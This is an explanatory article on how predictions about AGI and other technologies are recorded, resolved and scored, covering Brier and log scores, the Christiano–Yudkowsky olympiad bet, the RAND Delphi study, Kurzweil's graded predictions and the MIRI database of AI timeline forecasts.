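# Registries and Aggregators of Technology Forecasts: How Predictions about AGI Are Collected, Combined and Checked

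## What a forecast registry records and how forecasts are scored

A registry of technology forecasts is a public collection of dated predictions, kept so that anyone can check them later. Some registries hold statements that researchers found in old books and interviews. Others hold survey answers, tournament entries, or probabilities that volunteers entered on a website. Many also publish an aggregate, a single forecast that combines many, for example by taking their median. In recent years, most of the attention has gone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and to the year it will arrive.

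People make plans around the years forecast for AGI, so it matters how accurate the forecasters are, but this is hard to check directly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that experts have no track record on AGI itself. They do have a record on smaller questions, but its usefulness depends on how those questions were worded and how the forecasts were scored.

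### One prediction, from remark to resolution

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how AI would develop, looked for a prediction to bet on. They searched for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean one that would, in Christiano's words, "resolve before the end of days". They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would meet the "IMO grand challenge", a public call for a machine that wins gold. He then noticed that the organisers wanted the AI to be open-source before the contest began, which he called a foolish obstacle, and changed his forecast to whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, revised his estimates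 considerably, and ended at 8%.

A few months later, Christiano (2022) recorded both numbers in a checkable form in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. To count, an AI had to exist before the contest and win gold, under the challenge's time limits, at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and included a procedure for deciding which problem that was.

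A reader then opened a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, at Manifold, a site where people trade on outcomes in play money. A market price is an aggregate, since anyone who thinks it too high can bet it down. One early trader moved it from 58% to 40% and remarked that the money would now be locked up for years. Resolving a question means deciding that it has an answer and what the answer is. This market would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

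Even this wording had to be clarified. In July 2024 the title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Before the 2025 olympiad, traders argued about whether the market should resolve Yes if a new model solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano said he would now judge by the 2025 olympiad alone. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced models that had each solved five of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. The price jumped to 93%, Christiano confirmed the outcome, and the market resolved Yes.

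Most registries settle questions using resolution criteria, which are written conditions fixed beforehand. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast on public questions, has unusually explicit rules for writing them. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source and say what happens if that source stops publishing. Each question gets an open date, after which Metaculus strongly discourages edits; a close date, after which nobody can update a forecast; and an expected resolution date. A question should also pass the "clairvoyance test", which Metaculus credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. To pass, it must be clear enough that a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question about whether the US will lose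 first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

People still often write forecasting questions that are hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By the end of 2021 the parties could not agree on what "regularly" selling it meant, or what counted as a restaurant, and they needed an arbiter. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that Metaculus has had to annul roughly 8% of its questions. In a sample of 100 questions generated by their own system, a human checker would have annulled three, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

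The choice of judge matters too. Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had nearly the same headline as the one on Manifold, but its rules relied on two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets, for verification, so Christiano's concession would not have affected how it resolved.

### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, its forecasts can be scored, usually with a method that comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by shading their forecasts to suit their employer's scoring scheme, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

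The Brier score, in the version now in common use, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains this version for beginners.

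Suppose an event happens, and one person had said 10% and another 40%. The scores are (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36, so the second person did much better, despite having thought the event unlikely. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. On the olympiad bet Christiano's 8% comes to about 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% to about 0.71. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures.)

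The score rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *f*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what the forecaster says, and it is zero when they say what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Many rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which you earn points equal to the probability you gave to the actual outcome. If asked whether a fair die will land on six, you would average 0.72 points for the honest answer of 17% and 0.80 for claiming 5%.

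Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. Higher is better. The 10% and 40% forecasters would get −2.30 and −0.92. The log score penalizes false certainty heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to your score if you are right and subtracts 2.3 if you are wrong.

The other term in the equation, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for coin-flip questions but under 0.05 for events that happen one time in twenty, so a forecaster with no skill can get a good average score on such events by saying 5% every time. For this reason the US weather agency NOAA teaches that Brier scores from different samples should not be compared, and recommends a skill score, the proportional improvement over a standard forecast such as the historical average. In Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts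 scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, about 55% better than the 0.42 they would have scored by repeating the actual frequency of rain each time.

Squared error also partly explains the appeal of aggregates. Averaging the 10% and 40% forecasts gives 25%, which scores 0.5625 if the event happens, better than the two people's average score of 0.585. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, though it can easily score worse than the best of them. Some pooling formulas are more complex than a simple average.

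### Calibration, and how little one event says

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely come true. Brier included an early calibration check on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had put the chance below 20%, which is consistent with good calibration, but only half the time when the forecaster had put it at 80% or more.

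Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells you nothing about today. Brier thought the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, as long as the forecaster can justify them.

Bosse and colleagues point out that each outcome is a single draw from a distribution nobody observes, so telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 Brier points per question, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.09. It takes around 340 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. Forecasts about AI are far from independent, because one surprising year can push dozens of them the same way.

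Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal at the olympiad twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano proposed that a win should earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", in effect doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained an eighth of a bit. A commenter objected that a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, given how little effort either man had spent on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Luck in the choice of problems also affected the result. According to Epoch AI, the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the remaining one was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano's companion forecast, which gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, looks rather good by comparison.

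### The forms a forecast takes

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave the probability of an event by a fixed date, which is one of the easiest kinds of forecast to grade. Most registries contain a mixture of kinds, including some that are harder to grade.

| Form | Example | What a grader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | "AGI in 2030" | Measure the error in years, once AGI exists |
| Probability by a fixed year | "50% by 2030" | Score it when the year ends, or sooner if AGI arrives |
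| Year for a fixed probability | "The chance reaches 50% in 2030" | Score the 50% when that year ends |
| Full distribution | A curve over all future dates | Score it at any date, or at the moment of arrival |
| Vague remark | "It might be 2030" | Nothing, without guessing at a number |

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the prediction "AGI by 2030", read literally as 100%, gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. But the speaker may have meant only that AGI was more likely than not, and if the grader reads the claim as 60%, the score drops to 0.36. The score therefore depends heavily on the grader's guess about what the speaker meant. A forecast of "50% by 2030" gets 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives, so it is informative only as part of a large batch. "Might be 2030" is compatible with any outcome. A registry that drops such remarks avoids inventing numbers but introduces a selection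 effect, a distortion caused by which predictions enter the collection.

Single dates are also ambiguous, because a date can be a deadline, a most likely year, or a median with half the probability on either side. The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), about the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, resolved to 3 February 2025. The community date was 28 November 2025, nearly ten months too late. If that date is a median, its lateness alone isn't evidence of poor forecasting, because a good forecaster's medians should be too late about half the time.

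A full distribution avoids most of this. On Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), 21 forecasters together gave a 25% chance by June 2025, 50% by December 2025 and 75% by September 2026, with 9.6% of the probability falling after the start of 2030. Readers can use that distribution to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. They couldn't reconstruct it from the December 2025 median alone, which gives no information about the probability beyond 2030.

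A forecast with a deadline, such as "AGI by 2040", can come true on any day until then, but it can fail only when 2040 ends. If a collection of these forecasts is scored before all the deadlines pass, which is called early grading, most of the long-range ones are still open, so the short-range ones decide the result. Metaculus addresses a related problem on single questions by counting the score as zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned close. Otherwise a forecaster could gain by starting near 100%, when only a Yes can end the question, and lowering the forecast later.

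None of this helps if two people mean different things by the event. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, uses "AGI" as a stock example of an ambiguous term. One common definition requires systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level; a stricter one requires systems that match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. The gaps can be long. Electricity made factories more productive two to four decades after they began adopting it, though software spreads faster. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

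### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, usually as AI researchers, but nobody has checked whether they can forecast. Superforecasters are chosen for strong results in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics, and may know little about machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports forecasts from both groups on the same questions, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

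Company leaders and other public figures mostly don't answer questionnaires, so a registry keeper has to find their forecasts in interviews, essays and posts. These forecasters may see unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and money to raise.

Self-selected crowds are people who forecast on Metaculus or Manifold because they enjoy it. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these pools over-represent a particular sort of technologist, and they warn that somebody with a stake in AI could manipulate the price on thinly traded long-range markets. Pollsters choose samples of the public to resemble a whole population. Few of those respondents will have thought about AI timelines before the survey.

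The groups overlap, since a researcher at an AI company can also answer an expert survey and trade on Manifold. They tend to state their forecasts in different forms. Superforecasters in a tournament give probabilities on fixed questions, while a chief executive on a podcast says "maybe in a couple of years". Anyone comparing their skill has to account for that difference first.

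## Technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s, checked decades later

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so testing how well people forecast twenty or thirty years ahead requires forecasts made long ago. Only a few collections are old enough and specific enough to grade. They cover technology in general, though the earliest includes a forecast about machine intelligence.

### The RAND study and the Delphi method

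In 1963 and 1964, Gordon and Helmer, working with RAND, asked panels of experts to look up to fifty years ahead at scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), they reasoned that governments would plan decades ahead on intuition anyway, so forecasters might as well collect it systematically.

These forecasts used the Delphi method, which replaces a committee meeting with a series of questionnaires. Experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Keeping them apart was meant to reduce the influence of persuasive speakers and famous experts, and to make it easier for people to change their minds, since they hadn't defended their opinions in public.

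Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Slightly more than half of those worked for RAND or consulted for it. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. On the science panel the rounds went like this:

1. Experts listed inventions and discoveries that they thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers boiled the answers down to 49 items.
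2. Experts spread their probability for each item over a series of time periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance, and took the median and quartiles of those years.
3. Experts learned where the group stood. On ten items the organisers announced a consensus and invited objections. They sent back 17 others, some of them reworded, and asked anyone who disagreed with the majority to explain why.
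4. Experts saw the majority view again on the items still in dispute, this time next to the minority's reasons, and gave their final dates.

The panel's forecasts could change greatly between rounds. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, even though the minority had argued that the research had barely begun and that the public would object. The organisers could only guess at the cause, because they had reworded the item between rounds and the panel's membership had changed a little.

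Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. This shows that the experts agreed more, but a group can agree on the wrong date. The published agreement was also higher because the organisers had dropped some items that seemed relatively unimportant and on which the experts were far apart.

The automation panel estimated when there would be a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the third round, the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. The organisers then clarified that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000. No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000, so the last round had moved the forecast away from the later dates, which now look much more accurate.

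Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' median dates into pictures of future years. For 1984, they correctly predicted communication satellites, organ transplants and effective contraception, but wrongly predicted a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. They expected that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars and automated communication would have produced a universal language. The population panel forecast about 5.1 billion people in 2000, deliberately below a simple extrapolation of past growth, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

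The experts did at least express more uncertainty about events further in the future. On average, the gap between the quartiles was about as long as the time until the median date. For an event with a median of 2000, the quartiles would fall around 1988 and 2024. The year by which experts were 90% confident an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for 50%.

Many of the study's forecasts are too vague to allow an overall hit rate. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined some forecasts from 1964 whose wording matches RAND's. One was for a "central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet might count, but the date it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. "Reliable weather forecasts" is also ambiguous, because nobody said how accurate a reliable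 forecast had to be. Gordon and Helmer wrote that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would happen gradually.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It listed a hundred advances that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. The list is unusually convenient for graders because its length and deadline are fixed.

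Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, went through the list with a panel of eight experts from industry and academia. They worked independently, on a five-point scale:

- 1, "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that came true
- 3, "Not Yet": might still happen
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

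In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges agreed most on items with a plain meaning, like the satellite broadcasts, and least on items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

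Accuracy varied widely by field. In Albright's paper, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field, including transport, health, materials and defence.

Kahn and Wiener left it rather unclear how confident they were, which makes it hard to judge whether 45% is embarrassing. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They also said the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser looked for a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Five-to-one odds are a probability of 83%. If the second list went up to that, the items on the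 first list must have been above it, and the two men were far too confident.

If we give all hundred items a 90% chance, the Brier score is about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considered a more lenient reading, in which "a great likelihood" might be as low as 65%. That would give about 0.29, which is still worse. But this comparison leaves out the work of compiling the list, which Kahn and Wiener did. Nobody polled other experts about the same hundred items in 1967, so we can't tell how many of them seemed obvious at the time.

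### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a large number of predictions with dates attached in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Many are about computers, the field in which Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate. Kurzweil later bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Only one of the nine graded every statement. A second group graded them separately on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded the whole list.

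| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | About a quarter | About two thirds |

More than half of the grades for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were a flat "false". Kurzweil graded himself far higher. In one count he marked 102 of 108 predictions correct, and in another 127 of 147. The 127 included a dozen that he considered essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two.

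Part of the gap comes from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions. One grader marked the first false and the second true, and wondered in a comment whether the second was trivial. Kurzweil could divide the text differently, so 102 out of 108 and 42% of 172 are based on different counts. Another commenter pointed out that many of the predictions were far from independent, since a forecaster can present continued progress in computer chips as one prediction or as many.

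Even so, it is hard to get from 42% to 94% by counting differently, and Armstrong's conclusion that Kurzweil is poor at assessing himself seems right. (Self-grading remains common among people who forecast AI.)

The graders didn't agree very well. On the five-point scale, the grades for a 2019 prediction had an average standard deviation of 0.97. The standard deviation would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders said "true" and half said "false". They all agreed on only five predictions, and graded each one "false". Most of these were about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images. The graders disagreed most about the claim that computing would be so widespread that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue, which two people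 might grade differently even if they agreed about the facts.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he was right but early. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but checking his predictions later favors him, because most of them would stay true once they came true, so his score can hardly fall over time. A commenter noticed that two of his failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, seemed to come true in 2020. The cause was a pandemic, so this is weak evidence about his model of technology.

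Kurzweil's record also weakens Albright's 80% as evidence that computing is easy to forecast. Businesses were already buying computers when Kahn and Wiener predicted that they would use a lot of them. Kurzweil's forecasts covered a much shorter period and did much worse, probably because he predicted stranger things.

### Method and time horizon

Larger studies have pooled forecasts from many sources to find out what the accurate ones have in common. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones.

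Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that study, had written a longer report on the project for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that quantitative trend methods did better than expert opinion at predicting when things would happen, and warned against forecasts without dates, metrics or testable events.

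This counts slightly against Delphi, a way of collecting opinions, but nobody assigned the methods at random. People extrapolate trends when they have data, for instance on population or fuel efficiency, and those may be easier to forecast than an invention that doesn't exist yet. Trend methods can also go badly wrong outside the data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rise was closer to 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it did not accelerate sharply.

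An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This fits the impression in the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists have been better at judging what is feasible than when it will arrive or what will sell.

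Some experts have correctly predicted technological changes years ahead. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft executives wrote internal memos predicting that the web browser would become a platform to rival the operating system. But people remember those memos because they were right. A later Microsoft chief executive, with equally good information, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting significant market share.

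### Whether the hit rates mean anything

In most of these collections, between a quarter and a half of the forecasts proved correct, and people who have studied the collections closely disagree about how to interpret this.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes the optimistic side. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser did his research, and had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that nobody can predict such things. So he commissioned a firm called Arb Research to grade the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, chosen because they were famous for their stories and not for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and rated how difficult each prediction had been when the writer made it. These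 are the results for predictions at least thirty years out:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky finds a hit rate near one half impressive for predictions this specific, and considers Heinlein's record very bad. He agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but doesn't think this shows they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He also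 expects current forecasts about AI to do better, because people have put far more work into them than a novelist puts into an essay.

These results depend heavily on how predictions are counted, however. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If ambiguous cases count as misses, Asimov's score drops from 44% to 35%. Karnofsky's description of Kurzweil's record as between "mediocre" and "fine" also relies on counting "weakly true" predictions along with "true" ones. If only "true" counts, about one in eight of the grades for 2019 was a success. The strict count seems better for deciding whether to trust a forecaster's next list, especially one with many detailed claims that depend on each other. The generous count is more reasonable for judging only whether a forecaster got the general direction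 right.

Muehlhauser is more pessimistic, though more about the evidence than the forecasters. He set out to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. One reason was vague wording, but some precise forecasts could not be checked either. For example, one forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the available sources gave figures for other years. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. They also had little reason to try hard, since he found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

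The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious of his objections. Anyone can get a high score by predicting that the world's population will keep growing. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for what counts as "fine", and mentions two other retrospective studies that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. Those rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Arb's difficulty ratings help a bit, but the raters already knew the outcomes.

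Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to the Fye study from the same researchers. It covered only long-range forecasts, and its plan was registered in advance. He found its results hard to learn from too, for some of the same reasons.

Muehlhauser puts more trust in Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, which had precise questions and a plan for scoring them. People often cite those studies for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance about five years out, but when Muehlhauser checked, he found a smaller drop than he had assumed. The studies included questions with horizons of ten and twenty-five years. When Tetlock published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year ones had come due. Tetlock and colleagues published further results on the long-range questions in 2023.

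## The MIRI database of published AI predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, created the first systematic registry of predictions about human-level AI when it was still called the Singularity Institute. It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for statements about the future of AI, and they found 257, dating from 1950 onwards. Stuart Armstrong, who also ran the Kurzweil exercise, and Kaj Sotala, a MIRI researcher, analysed the statements.

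Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, concluded that there seems to be no such thing as an expert on when AI will be developed. One of their several reasons, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, later turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error.

### Turning remarks into dates

Only 95 of the 257 statements gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. The rest included scenarios, plans for building an AI, and arguments that AI is impossible. The 95 came in many different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, published the spreadsheet along with his rules:

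- If the predictor gave a range, use the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, use that year.
- If the source collected several experts' opinions, use the median expert's.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, use that date without adjusting it.

Turning a remark like "within thirty years" into a single date required judgement. If someone said it in 2000, the date could be 2015, the midpoint of the range, or 2030, the deadline. Armstrong decided by reading extracts from the sources, and encouraged other people to make their own estimates. One entry was his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stood by.

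The research project AI Impacts later interpreted the statements differently, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. For each statement, it looked for the earliest year by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. AI Impacts noted that Armstrong's rules could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant about the same thing. Its own rules can make people look too pessimistic, since somebody who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median was 2037 on the first measure and 2033 on the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules.

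### What Armstrong and Sotala found

The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven predictions fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence of poor forecasting. People listen to experts because they expect training and experience to lead to the right answer, but here they had led to contradictory answers.

This is hard to dispute for individual experts. If one says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reasonably argues that the predictions taken together may still be informative.

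Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. One is that people always predict AI in fifteen to twenty-five years, near enough to make their work relevant but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their careers. Of the 95 predictions, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, which gives the theory some support. This count doesn't show why people chose those dates, and Armstrong's midpoint rule may have added a few, since it can turn "within forty years" into twenty.

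The other theory is the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named it in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers. Their predicted dates reportedly matched the years they would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

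Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. About a sixth would have fallen in that range if the gaps had been spread evenly over sixty years. AI Impacts tested the law by comparing predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. Under the law, a 70-year-old should expect AI much sooner than a 30-year-old does, so the two should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017. Maes may still have been right about uploading, which could save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would.

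### Reasons to expect poor judgement

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts do best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when they agree about what they are looking at, and especially when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone predicting human-level AI is dealing with a unique event and a machine that has never existed, and will probably get no feedback for decades. The only factor clearly in the predictor's favour is that everyone expects some errors.

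They also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that mostly takes effort and money, and people can forecast it fairly well. Video games, for instance, often come out late but seldom extremely late. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would estimate when the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, will be proved. Human-level AI seemed even harder to predict, because nobody could say which ideas were missing. Many predictors nevertheless assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. That follows only if the remaining work is grind, and they often didn't argue that it was.

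These are good reasons for low expectations, but they don't measure how accurate anyone was. Armstrong and Sotala relied on comparisons between groups for that.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, and that the graphs of the two groups' predictions were almost identical. They suggested that both groups were using similar psychological procedures, so the experts' knowledge added nothing. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the finding in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

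In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted that the published spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. She concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had probably used a column called "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how a predictor had arrived at a date. It seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Sixty-two predictions had that label.

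An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore be classed as a non-expert. Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but thought these made the result nearly worthless as evidence about experts.

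AI Impacts had already sorted the predictors into four groups, which separate AGI researchers from other AI researchers, and Armstrong used these groups for a new comparison. The percentages below are Armstrong's and include predictions from before 2000. The medians are from AI Impacts.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year, since 2000 | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
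|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though they are very small. Armstrong thought that all of them except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. For the AI researchers outside AGI, that preference looks weak to me because 27% chose those dates and 23% chose dates more than 75 years away.

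AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests two possible explanations for the 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher. One group may know more, or people who are already optimistic about a field may be more likely to join it. AI Impacts guessed that this selection effect could move a median by around two decades, which would be enough to explain the whole gap.

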